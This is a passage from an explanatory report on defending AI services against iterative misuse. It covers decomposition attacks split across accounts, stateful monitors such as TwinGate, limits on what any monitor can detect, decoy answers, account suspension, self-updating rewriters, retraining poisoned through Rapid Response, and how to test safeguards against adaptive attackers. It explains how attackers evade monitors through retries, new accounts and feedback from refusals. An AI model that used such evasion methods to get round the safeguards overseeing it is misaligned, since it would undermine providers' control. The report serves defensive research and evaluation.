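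L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ log [ e^(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ e^(z_i·z_j/τ) ].

The outer sum runs over P(i), the other pieces of the same task, and the inner one over every other request in the training batch. The constant τ controls how strongly the closest requests dominate. The penalty falls when request i moves closer to the other pieces of its task and away from everything else. Harmless requests appear only in the inner sum, so training pushes harmful requests away from them but doesn't pull the harmless ones together. The researchers also put the original, unsplit request in each group during training to give dissimilar pieces a common point to move towards.

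In use, TwinGate compares each new request with the stored ones.

1. An ordinary embedding model checks whether the request means nearly the same as an earlier one. If it does, the system repeats its earlier verdict.
2. Otherwise, the specially trained model looks for an earlier request that might belong to the same harmful task. If one is close enough, the system blocks the new request.
3. If neither model finds a match, the system allows the request. It stores every request and verdict for later comparisons.

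The first piece of a task normally passes, because the system has nothing to match it with. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two matches instead of one delayed the first block to request 3.40 on average and lowered recall from 77% to 73%.

On tasks it had not seen in training, TwinGate caught more than 76% while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. A version of the sequential monitor given a fixed window of the same mixed stream blocked more than 10% of harmless requests, which isn't surprising because it was designed to follow a single conversation. TwinGate's two embedding models have about 400 million parameters, and it handled over 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors. One processor could store 6 million requests, or about 14 hours of traffic on a service with 10 million exchanges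 a day. When storage ran short, the system merged similar entries, and it still worked well with room for only a quarter of the traffic.

An automated decomposition attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. Attackers who knew the model's exact weights succeeded 18% of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped them, because failed requests stayed in the database and made later ones easier to match.

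However, the rule in step 2 applies even when the two matching requests come from different people, so it can't distinguish one attacker from two strangers who each want one piece for a legitimate reason. The reported false-positive rate is probably a poor guide to how often such users would be blocked, because the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and few are likely to have asked for the same things as the attacks. Even a rate of 0.2% would mean 20,000 wrongful blocks a day on the service with 10 million daily exchanges. Because of step 1, a wrongly blocked question also stays blocked for everyone who asks it afterwards.

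### Two situations that look identical

Two of TwinGate's designers later helped study how well any monitor could do. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues imagined an ideal defender with the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and exact labels for the accounts that the service can link. This defender can also recognise perfectly what each request would provide, and the only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers.

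Suppose a harmful task needs pieces A, B and C, and three unconnected accounts each ask for one. The accounts could belong to a single attacker or to three strangers with legitimate purposes. The requests, accounts and times are the same in both cases, so any monitor has to treat them alike. Allowing all three requests lets the attacker succeed in the first case, and blocking one refuses a legitimate request in the second.

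A better classifier can't remove the ambiguity, because the model's answers, embeddings and activations all derive from the requests and so are identical in both situations too. This applies to exchange classifiers and linear probes as well as the clustering monitor.

The researchers also calculated what protection costs in wrongful blocks. Suppose that for every attacker's request for a certain piece there are c harmless requests for the same thing, and nothing distinguishes them. A defender that blocks the attacker's request with probability r must block the harmless ones with the same probability, which costs r × c wrongful blocks on average. The cheapest way to disrupt a task is to block the piece that the fewest harmless users want. Let D be the total number of harmless requests for the cheapest piece of each task. If the defender can afford B wrongful blocks and the attacker tries once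 for each piece, the lowest attack success rate that it can guarantee for every task is

max(0, 1 − B/D).

The researchers' data contained 11,393 such harmless requests. D was 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of them. A defender who could block only 1%, about 114 requests, could not reduce the attack success rate below 94%.

This calculation assumes that harmless requests come from accounts that look as new as the attacker's. If the same known accounts keep asking for a piece while the attacker uses new ones, the defender can serve the known accounts and block the new ones. When the researchers arranged their data this way, the ideal defender stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of the harmless requests. They also tried many random arrangements between these extremes. With a 1% limit on wrongful blocks, the median attack success rate was 80%, and most results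 lay between 36% and 91%.

So the outcome depends on how harmless users behave, which neither side controls. A company that sells specialised access to a few hundred laboratories is probably close to the favourable case, while a free chatbot that anyone can join is much closer to the unfavourable one.

Retries remove most of the defender's advantage. With a 1% limit, the attack success rate in the favourable arrangement rises from zero to 37% if everyone may try twice for each piece, and to 92% with 16 tries. Harmless users also retry after a block, so refusing them every time uses up the defender's limit much faster. This result assumes that the provider counts every blocked request. If it counts only the users who never get an answer, retries make no difference to the ideal defender. With real monitors, rewording a request may also get it through.

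### A test with 91 tasks

To compare actual defences, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks with unauthorised purposes, which commercial models refused when asked directly. The tasks require 365 separate pieces of code. The researchers used software tests to check that the code worked, and that each of the 11,393 harmless requests produced the same functionality as its counterpart in an attack. They also rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that a monitor could not succeed by recognising a writing style.

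They compared ten policies, including one with no defence, and set the thresholds on separate tasks. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated, ordinary ones. The table gives results for one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attack success, familiar tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
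| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model, one request at a time | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative monitor, based on Yueh-Han and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Monitor given descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
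| Separate record of capabilities, judged by a model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching against a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

None of the ten stopped attacks while staying within the limits. On familiar tasks, the cumulative monitor did best of those within the limits, but it still let 97.6% of attacks through. On new types of task, its threshold was badly placed, and it blocked almost two thirds of the matched requests. Even when the researchers chose new thresholds after seeing the results, the best policy within the 1% limit let 96.3% of attacks through.

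Five of the eight scoring methods ranked a request for a relevant piece above an ordinary request about 97 to 99% of the time, so poor understanding of the requests doesn't explain these failures. But once the researchers removed some telltale wording from their data, the methods were close to guessing when distinguishing an attacker's request from a harmless one for the same piece.

Retries were as damaging as the theory suggests. In one favourable set of trials, two simple policies held average attack success to 9% and 0% on the first attempt, but one retry per piece raised both to about 99%. Attackers could also use the allow-or-block decisions alone to learn which requests would pass.

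The rows for particular products are weaker evidence than they look, because Sun and colleagues tested adapted versions. Every monitor that used a language model as a judge used one with only 2 billion parameters. Their version of TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens of each request, typically under 5% of the text. A repaired version recognised relevant requests better but still had no usable threshold. The last row of the table is more persuasive, because a policy with perfect recognition can't fail by misreading requests.

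The tasks were all synthetic and about computer security, and the researchers had to construct the matched requests. The result depends on how many harmless users want the same pieces as real attackers, but there are no public data on this. With only one matched request for each attacker's request, the cumulative monitor held attack success on new tasks to 40% at the first attempt, but success rose to 84% with five attempts. Some dangerous biological work may be closer to this one-to-one ratio than programming is, since fewer people have an ordinary reason to ask about it.

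The 1% limit is also debatable. In one of the simulations, the matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. Blocking 25.5% of them would affect about 0.016% of harmless requests. That is roughly 1,600 a day on the service with 10 million exchanges, fewer than the 5,000 from Anthropic's probe cascade. Sun and colleagues object that a large volume of unrelated traffic makes a policy seem less disruptive than it is. They are right that the disruption falls on a small group, a quarter of whose requests would fail. But a provider can identify some of that group in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do when they vet researchers and organisations for wider access.

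For the most serious harms, a provider might withhold one essential piece of the task from everyone it has not vetted. Retries would not defeat this rule as long as the monitor recognised the piece in any wording. The provider would also have to know in advance which tasks to block and which pieces they require. That may be feasible for a short list of weapons, but hardly for cyberattacks, because their pieces are often ordinary programming.

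### What a defender can add

The proof covers only what a service can work out from the requests and the links it already has between accounts. It doesn't apply to a defender who has independent evidence of who is asking, makes new identities harder or more expensive to create, or controls what users do with the answers.

Reliable identity checks can link an attacker's accounts through payment records or verified organisations. They also make regular harmless customers recognisable, which moves the service towards the favourable arrangement. But people without a verifiable employer or a payment card may lose access. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which let users prove that they meet a condition without revealing who they are.

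A charge or waiting period for each new account limits how many new identities and retries an attacker can get. It is likely to work much better against an automated search than against a split task. The 91 tasks needed four pieces each on average, so an attacker who used a new account for every piece would need only about four accounts per task. A charge that makes a search with hundreds of thousands of queries unaffordable may be trivial for that attacker.

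Providers can control how answers are used most practically when the model acts as an agent. They can run the agent in a closed environment, restrict its tools or require authorisation for the particular systems it will work on. They can also observe what it does, which could let them link two sessions that probe the same company's network even if the accounts and instructions share nothing. The proof doesn't rule out using this kind of evidence. The espionage group told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing, which a provider could check with the network's owner. A provider can't make a similar check when a user copies text or code from a chat window and runs it on another machine.

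## Responding to a detection

When a monitor flags a query, the provider can refuse, give a safer answer, delay the reply, ask a person to review it, suspend the account or retrain its classifiers. Because the attacker learns from each reply, this choice affects the rest of the attack as well as the flagged query. A visible refusal encourages the attacker to retry, and Sun and colleagues proved that retries can wear down even an ideal stateful monitor.

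| Response | What the attacker learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | This wording failed | The attacker knows at once to change it |
| Give a safer answer | Little, if it reads like any other answer | Harmless users may not notice that something is missing |
| Delay the reply | Something triggered a check, unless every reply is equally slow | Harmless users wait too |
| Ask a person to review | Nothing, if the service otherwise behaves normally | Too slow to stop the answer, and staff read private text |
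| Suspend the account | The provider noticed the account, though perhaps not which query gave it away | Some harmless users lose access |
| Retrain the classifier | A prompt that used to work has stopped working | It comes after the first successes |

### How much a reply gives away

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a number on this feedback. Let I be the average information, in bits, that one reply gives the attacker about whether the attack is succeeding. They derived that an attacker who accepts a probability ε of failure needs at least

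log₂(1/ε) / I queries.

For ε = 1%, the numerator is about 6.6 bits. An attacker who gets 0.1 bits per reply would need at least 66 queries, and one who gets 0.01 bits would need at least 660.

One study ran jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack on seven models. Attacks that used the model's replies took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's reasoning. Doubling the information halved the number of queries. Attacks that repeatedly paraphrased the prompt without using the replies showed no such pattern. The study's formula treats an attack as guessing a hidden fact about the target, which isn't quite the same as finding a prompt that works, so the measurements are better evidence than the formula. These results are a good reason to hide token probabilities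 and raw reasoning from users.

If the attacker sees only "blocked" or "allowed", and 999 in 1,000 replies are "blocked", each reply gives at most about 0.011 bits of information on average. This slows an attacker but doesn't stop them, as the UK AI Security Institute's search showed.

A refusal can also reveal whether the prompt classifier, the model or the answer classifier stopped a query, which lets an attacker work on one component at a time. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component was responsible, and that attackers could infer it for GPT-5.

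1. Make all refusals look alike. When a classifier blocks a query, for example, the provider can have the protected model write the refusal.
2. Run a flagged query through every remaining stage anyway, so that the response time doesn't show where it failed.
3. Keep the safeguard models private, along with their close relatives. That means not publishing their weights or offering them as a separate moderation service. Training them on private data, or building them from an unpublished model, also makes it harder for an attacker to practise on a substitute.

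Running every stage uses compute that an early block would have saved, but only on flagged queries, which are a tiny share of traffic. A block is harder to disguise when the answer is streamed, because the point where the answer stops shows roughly which words triggered the classifier. OpenAI's pauses could also reveal to an attacker that an activation classifier had reacted, even if the answer then resumes.

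Uniform refusals also hinder harmless users, since a chemist whose question the system wrongly blocks gets no hint why. An appeal to a human reviewer who replies the next day would help the chemist but be of little use to an automated search.

### Decoy answers

A provider could go further and give the attacker false feedback. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that responds to a harmful request with text that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing useful. When the protected model refuses, a second model writes this decoy from a short summary of the request. A third model checks whether the decoy would pass for real harmful content and sends it back for improvement if not. If an automated search accepts the decoy as a successful jailbreak, it stops.

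A decoy may need only one detection because it can end the search at the first clumsy attempt, whereas an ordinary filter has to catch every later version of the prompt. With GPT-4.1 mini as the protected model, decoys cut the average success rate of a single-message search from 87% to 35%, and that of a multi-turn attack from 91% to 30%. When an output filter was already in place, adding decoys cut the success rate of the multi-turn attack from 15% to under 1%, but that of the single-message search only from 46% to 37%.

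These results probably overstate how well the method works. The attack programs and the defence's own judge both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, so the defence had tested its decoys on nearly the same system that they had to fool. Zhao and colleagues also didn't report a test against attackers who knew about the decoys. Such an attacker could check each apparent success with a different model and carry on if it turned out to be fake. The decoys would still make the attacker's feedback less reliable, but they would no longer end the search.

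My main objection would be the effect on harmless users, if the method did not already have this weakness against informed attackers.

With decoys, a user whose harmless question is wrongly blocked would get convincing nonsense instead of a refusal. At 5,000 wrongful blocks a day, some of those users would be asking about poisons or drug interactions and might act on what they read. Zhao and colleagues found no loss on a test of instruction-following, but that test contains little that a model would refuse, so it would rarely trigger the decoys. A true, general answer without operational detail is safer. It also gives the attacker a less clear signal than a refusal, though someone gathering the instructions for a task in pieces may still find it useful.

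### Suspending accounts

Suspension limits the number of tries directly. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the monitor flags every try that fails, and the provider closes an account at its third flag. An account is useless to the attacker only if its first three tries all fail, so it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%.

The attacker therefore needs about 330 accounts on average. With 230 accounts the chance of success is about 50%, and with 1,000 it is 95%.

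The price of an account then determines the cost of the attack. The prices below are illustrative. For the last column, we assume the attacker has learned enough to raise the chance of success per try to 1%, which reduces the average number of accounts needed to about 34.

| Price per account | Average cost at 0.1% per try | Average cost at 1% per try |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $330 | $34 |
| $20 | $6,700 | $670 |
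| $200 | $67,000 | $6,700 |

Banning accounts after three flags adds the most to the cost of long searches. If a monitor had flagged only half of the 660,000 or more queries in the UK institute's search, this rule would have used up at least 110,000 accounts. Even at $1 each, they would have added at least $110,000 to the few hundred dollars spent on queries.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that every failed try leads to a flag. Many attempts fail because the model itself refuses, and a provider may not count those. If each try succeeds with probability s and draws a flag with probability f, an account succeeds with probability

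1 − (f / (f + s))³.

If the monitor flags only one failed try in ten, each account has about a 2.9% chance of success, and the attacker again needs only about 34 accounts. The missed detections help the attacker about as much as a prompt ten times more likely to succeed.

Delaying replies has a similar effect, because the attacker can make up the time with more accounts. A one-minute wait after each of 660,000 flagged queries would take 458 days on one account but only 11 hours across 1,000. A provider can also delay suspension, for instance by closing accounts in weekly batches. The attacker then can't tell which query led to the suspension, but can keep using the account until the next batch is closed.

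Harmless users collect flags too. If a user sends n messages in a month and the false-positive rate is f, the expected number of false flags is m = nf. Assuming that errors are independent, the chance of three or more is approximately

1 − e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2).

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 50 messages a day can expect 0.75 false flags a month and has a 4% chance of losing their account. The table applies this to the service with 10 million exchanges a day.

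| False-positive rate | Messages per user per day | Users | Wrongful suspensions in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | 200,000 | about 8,100 |
| 0.05% | 5 | 2,000,000 | about 130 |
| 0.005% | 50 | 200,000 | about 13 |

The first two rows have the same number of false flags, but heavy users are far more likely to collect three. If each wrongful suspension cost the provider $50 in support, refunds and lost business, the total for the first row would be about $400,000 a month. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold prevents more than 99% of these suspensions, so greater accuracy helps much more under a three-flag rule than under a rule that blocks single answers. In practice, false flags would cluster among certain users. If all those in the first row fell on the 5% of users who work in fields such as biology or security, nearly all of those 10,000 people would lose their accounts.

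Flags also have to expire, because otherwise about 99% of the heavy users in the first row would lose their accounts within a year. But if flags expire after a month, an attacker can make two tries per account each month without losing any accounts. With 500 accounts, that gives 1,000 tries and a 63% chance of success every month.

Human review is much more practical for suspensions than for single alarms. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all roughly 5,100 daily alarms would take more than 100 full-time staff. Reviewing only the accounts that reach three flags, about 270 a day in the first row, would take about six. Reading an account's flagged messages together also gives the reviewer more evidence than reading a single message.

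### A defence that updates during the attack

Refusals and suspensions leave the defence unchanged, so whatever an attacker learns about it stays true. Kaneko and colleagues tried to change that with a small language model that rewrites every prompt before it reaches the protected model and keeps learning while the service runs.

1. The researchers first train the rewriter to turn a jailbreak back into the plain harmful request behind it.
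2. They then train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that lead the protected model to answer harmless prompts and refuse harmful ones.
3. In use, the system treats any prompt that the protected model refuses as harmful, and adjusts the rewriter to make such refusals more likely. These updates run at every fifth step. The rewriter also practises on old examples, both harmful and harmless, to keep it from forgetting them.

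An iterative attack sends many near-copies of one prompt, which would push the rewriter further and further in the same direction until it handled other prompts badly. The researchers therefore damp repeated updates. Each update is a list of numbers, g_t, that says how to change the rewriter's parameters. The system keeps a running average of past updates,

v_t = 0.8 · v_(t−1) + 0.2 · g_t,

and splits each new update into a part that points along the past average and a part at right angles to it. It keeps 1% of the repeated part and all of the new part:

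g′_t = 0.01 · g_t(repeated) + g_t(new).

If past updates point along the first axis and the new one is (3, 1), the rewriter damps the first coordinate and moves by (0.03, 1). Removing this damping raised attack success on Llama 3 by about 11 percentage points, more than removing any other component.

The table gives results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. An attack counts as successful if Llama Guard classified the answer as harmful. The last column measures how poorly the model predicts good answers to harmless questions, so lower is better.

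| Defence | Genetic search | Rewriting by a model (PAIR) | Branching search | Attacker trained on feedback | Error on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 69% | 62% | 73% | 6.8 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 63% | 66% | 59% | 67% | 7.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 56% | 60% | 50% | 62% | 9.2 |
| Reconstructing the prompt from the answer | 45% | 56% | 52% | 58% | 9.5 |
| Optimised defensive wording | 47% | 61% | 55% | 54% | 7.3 |
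| Rewriter without live updates | 40% | 43% | 41% | 47% | 5.7 |
| Rewriter with live updates | 23% | 30% | 24% | 33% | 5.9 |

SmoothLLM, which had nearly eliminated attacks based on meaningless character strings, lowered the success rate of these searches by only 9 to 12 percentage points. The rewriter did much better. On two open models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, it reduced success rates from 78–99% to 30–38%, which is still high. Live updates account for between a third and a half of the rewriter's improvement, and it added only a few milliseconds of delay.

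The attackers could react to the defence but didn't know how it worked. Each search ran against the defended system and used its replies, and the researchers trained the rewriter without the type of attack being tested. But the attacks were standard programs that nobody had redesigned to survive rewriting or to mislead the updates. Some also made few attempts; PAIR, for example, made at most 20 per goal.

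The mix of traffic in the test also helped the defence. The test data contained about 2,000 harmful tasks and 4,000 harmless ones, so a refused prompt was quite likely to be an attack. On a large service, most refused prompts may well come from harmless users. The system would then learn to refuse those prompts more firmly, and training on old harmless examples might not fully correct this. The system also learns nothing from attacks that the model answers, because only refusals trigger an update.

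### Learning from caught attacks

Developers can learn from a successful attack only if someone finds it afterwards. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers work on blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears, rather than look for a perfect defence. Once the provider has caught an example, a language model generates many variants of it for other harmful requests. The provider then retrains its guard model on these variants and ordinary harmless prompts.

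The tests covered six types of jailbreak and three protected models, with Llama Guard 2 as the guard. After one example of each type, retraining the guard cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and the success rate of altered versions by 93.6%. When the retraining used no generated variants of the examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when a model made 1,000 attempts at variants per type. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

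The researchers had prepared the altered versions in advance, so the attacks were not adapted to the retrained guard. The method also doesn't prevent the first successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues say that it works best when the provider can find and block a new jailbreak quickly, and when misuse requires a long series of answers. If one answer could do serious damage, relying on a later repair would be a mistake. If an iterative attacker keeps a working jailbreak private, the provider may also have no example to learn from.

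Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how quickly a detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained it every week on all the earlier prompts, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of attacks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as retraining with human labels for every prompt.

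Retraining a detector on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. If the detector labels a new kind of attack harmless, the next version learns to let that attack through. Researchers found several conditions in which this retraining helped little or did harm.

| Set-up | False-positive rate | Missed without retraining | Missed with own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
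| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining on only the least certain half of the prompts | 1% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

With human labels, the detectors in the second and third rows missed only 0.2%, so the errors came from the labels, not the shortage of data. The least certain prompts are also the ones whose labels are most often wrong, which is a drawback of retraining on them to save compute.

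The main result depends on attacks that change slowly. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and included only single-message jailbreaks written by people. About 3,000 of the 3,900 examples came from just 76 published templates combined with different harmful requests, so the same templates kept reappearing after the detector had been trained on them. When the researchers tried two kinds of automated attack absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers for one kind and 14% for the other.

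The labels would also be much less accurate on real traffic. In this dataset, a 0.1% false-positive rate puts about 20 harmless prompts among nearly 3,900 correctly labelled jailbreaks. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, the same rate would put 10,000 harmless prompts among the 100 real attacks. A detector retrained on those labels would mostly learn to block harmless users. A provider could have people check the positive labels, or add to the training data only cases where a separate check of the answer also found harm.

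Piet and colleagues tested a check of this kind for finding new jailbreaks. When an answer looks harmful, the system separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request itself, then tries that part with ten other harmful requests on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak. The check caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated attacks. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so on a large service it would raise far too many false alarms for automatic retraining, and analysts could examine only a sample of the flagged prompts.

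Attackers can also target the retraining. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can corrupt the retrained classifier by getting specially prepared jailbreaks into a Rapid Response system. In the worst cases, the classifier blocked every harmless prompt of a chosen kind or missed 96% of harmful ones, with only 1% of the training data affected. The paper reports that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its safeguards, so the risk extends beyond research systems. An overall false-positive rate could hide the damage if it affects only one subject or format. Before releasing a retrained classifier, a provider should therefore compare it with the previous version on known attacks and on harmless prompts from many separate subjects and formats. People should also inspect a sample of the generated training examples.

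## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

A provider can check within hours whether a retrained classifier blocks known attacks. An iterative attacker will change those attacks, so the provider also needs to know how much work the next successful attack will take. A test that can measure this has six steps.

1. State what the attacker can see and spend. This includes whether a refusal reveals which safeguard acted, how many queries and accounts the attacker has, and whether the provider bans accounts during the test.
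2. Write a scoring rubric for each forbidden question, so that everyone agrees in advance what counts as harm.
3. Fix the false-positive rate on traffic that resembles the service's own, and leave the thresholds alone while the attacks run.
4. Run known attacks. For comparison, send the original requests with the same number of tries, and attack the model without its defences.
5. Bring in attackers, both people and programs, who know the design and can revise their attacks after each failure.
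6. Report the effort behind the failures as well as the successes.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan. The institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly and to combine the evidence in a written justification that outsiders can review. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such a document, known as a safety case.

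### Access and false positives

McKenzie and colleagues let their attacker see which safeguard refused each query. The UK institute's automated search received only a signal of whether each query passed, but it faced no bans. A test without bans measures only the classifier. To find out what the whole service can withstand, the provider should repeat the test with bans in force and count the accounts the attacker uses up.

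A defence looks stronger than it is when it is tested at a false-positive rate that no service would tolerate. McKenzie and colleagues set every pipeline they tested to refuse 15% of harmless queries, which they describe as highly favourable to the defender. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of detectors that read a model's internal activations, uses rates of 5% and 1%. Even 1% would mean 100,000 wrongful refusals a day on the service with 10 million daily exchanges. The evaluation also examines whether thresholds set on curated harmless prompts still hold on traffic closer to real use.

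### Errors in grading

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so other language models usually grade them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that these graders use different definitions of success, and that one may reject an answer another accepts.

Timm and colleagues built a rubric for each question from the harmful details in a jailbroken model's answers. An answer counted as a success if one grader found that it complied, a second found that it stayed on the subject, and a third found at least half of the listed details. Compared with human labels for 600 answers, the graders wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes, including about a third of those in biology.

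Suppose a jailbreak really works on 75% of the questions, roughly the level at which Timm and colleagues call it universal. Graders with these error rates would report a success rate of

0.75 × (1 − 0.236) + 0.25 × 0.023 ≈ 58%,

so the jailbreak would not count. The published totals are therefore probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

A grader's wrong acceptances distort the results more in a test of iterative attacks, because the attacker keeps the best of many answers. If a grader wrongly accepts 2.3% of failures and its errors are independent, then 100 failed answers to one question have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.977^100) of including at least one apparent success. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the grader on the whole procedure, including the selection of the best answer. They also advise computing the final score with a different grader from the one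 that guided the attack.

### Known attacks and informed attackers

McKenzie and colleagues put two classifiers around Qwen3-14B, an open model, one to read prompts and one to read answers. Both classifiers were versions of Gemma 2, a smaller model, given written instructions and a few examples. The researchers then tried to get answers to harmful requests with no plausible innocent use. A standard attack, with 40 tries per request, succeeded on none. An attack built for this pipeline succeeded on 71%, counting only answers with the highest possible harm score. Another version, developed only on a substitute pipeline, succeeded on 33%.

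The purpose-built attack did worse than the standard one when the model had no safeguards. A tester who chose attacks by their success against the unprotected model would have discarded the one needed to test the defence.

The same gap appears in larger studies. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The UK AI Security Institute's search found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers, although more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one fully successful attack on them.

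Testing a defence against known attacks is misleading, partly because developers have often trained the defence on those attacks or similar ones. The attacks were also designed for other systems, so stopping them all doesn't show that the defence would stop attacks adapted to it.

Some of the 12 defences targeted prompt injection, in which third-party text misdirects a model working for an honest user. Their failure rates therefore don't carry over directly to classifiers for weapons questions. But the clustering monitors described earlier, which do target jailbreaks, also did well against unmodified searches and badly against redesigned ones.

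People still find attacks that programs miss. On a selection of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so this compares many people's combined results with one program's. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system. They also recommend that designers spend some time trying to break their own defences, since designers are often best placed to see the weaknesses.

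Known attacks are still worth running first because they take little effort and a failure is conclusive. Timm and colleagues use them to define a minimum standard, but say that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. In their tests, the combinations of model and subject that were weakest against random mixtures of known techniques were also weakest against an expert's choices (the rank correlation was 0.93). A simple test can therefore show where a defence is weak even when it underestimates how weak. However, both sets of attacks were fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't show that the ranking would hold against an attacker who adapts.

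### Counting the attacker's effort

The number of tries allowed can change which attack looks more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on Vicuna, an older open model. One repeatedly rewrites the prompt and succeeded on 64% of goals when it could collect up to 25 answers per goal. The other uses a fixed fictional scenario and succeeded on 32% with only one answer per goal. When each could collect at most five, the success rates became 16% and 66%. This change also reduced the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not fully explain the reversal.

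*TRACE* (2026) combines effort and success in one figure:

cost per success = average budget spent per goal / attack success rate.

Suppose an attack on the bare model uses 20 queries per goal and succeeds on 80% of goals, which is 25 queries per success. It uses 300 queries per goal against the defended model and succeeds on 10%, which is 3,000 queries per success. The defence has multiplied the queries needed per success by 120. A provider should also report the absolute cost, because 3,000 queries at a tenth of a cent each cost only $3.

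If the attack never succeeds, the formula divides by zero, so the tester can instead use the highest success rate consistent with the result. With no successes on 100 goals, that is about 3% at 95% confidence, so each success would take at least 300 / 0.03 = 10,000 queries. This lower limit applies only to the attack tested, and a better attack could need far fewer queries.

### What a few vulnerabilities can show

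Human red-teamers rarely break a strong defence, so the ranking of Anthropic's four systems depends on very few successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues reported each system's high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries without uncertainty ranges. The table gives rates per 100,000 queries and adds ranges based on the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events to expect at a constant rate.

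| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

For the last row, let λ be the number of vulnerabilities that 198,000 queries would reveal on average. The lower end of the range is the λ at which the chance of finding one or more is only 2.5%:

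1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025.

The upper end is the λ at which the chance of finding one or none is only 2.5%:

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57.

Dividing by 198 gives about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. For the separate classifiers, the same method gives about 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand. The newest system could therefore be anywhere from no more robust than the oldest to a hundred times as robust.

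Two ranges can overlap even when the systems really differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. The oldest and newest systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the newest received 22% of the queries. If both were equally vulnerable, the chance that the newest would account for no more than one of the 14 is

0.78^14 + 14 × 0.22 × 0.78^13 ≈ 15%.

The evidence therefore suggests this ranking but doesn't establish it. If red-teamers had sent the newest system three times as many queries and found three vulnerabilities, the rate would have been the same, but the probability would have fallen to about 2%.

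The evidence is somewhat stronger for the three newer designs as a group, all of which have a classifier that reads the answer with its prompt. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction 4 to 5% of the time. But the designs were grouped after the results were known, so this figure looks more convincing than it should.

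All these calculations assume that discoveries are independent of each other. In practice, one skilled participant may find several vulnerabilities, and participants learn from earlier rounds, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Weak points in the red-teaming

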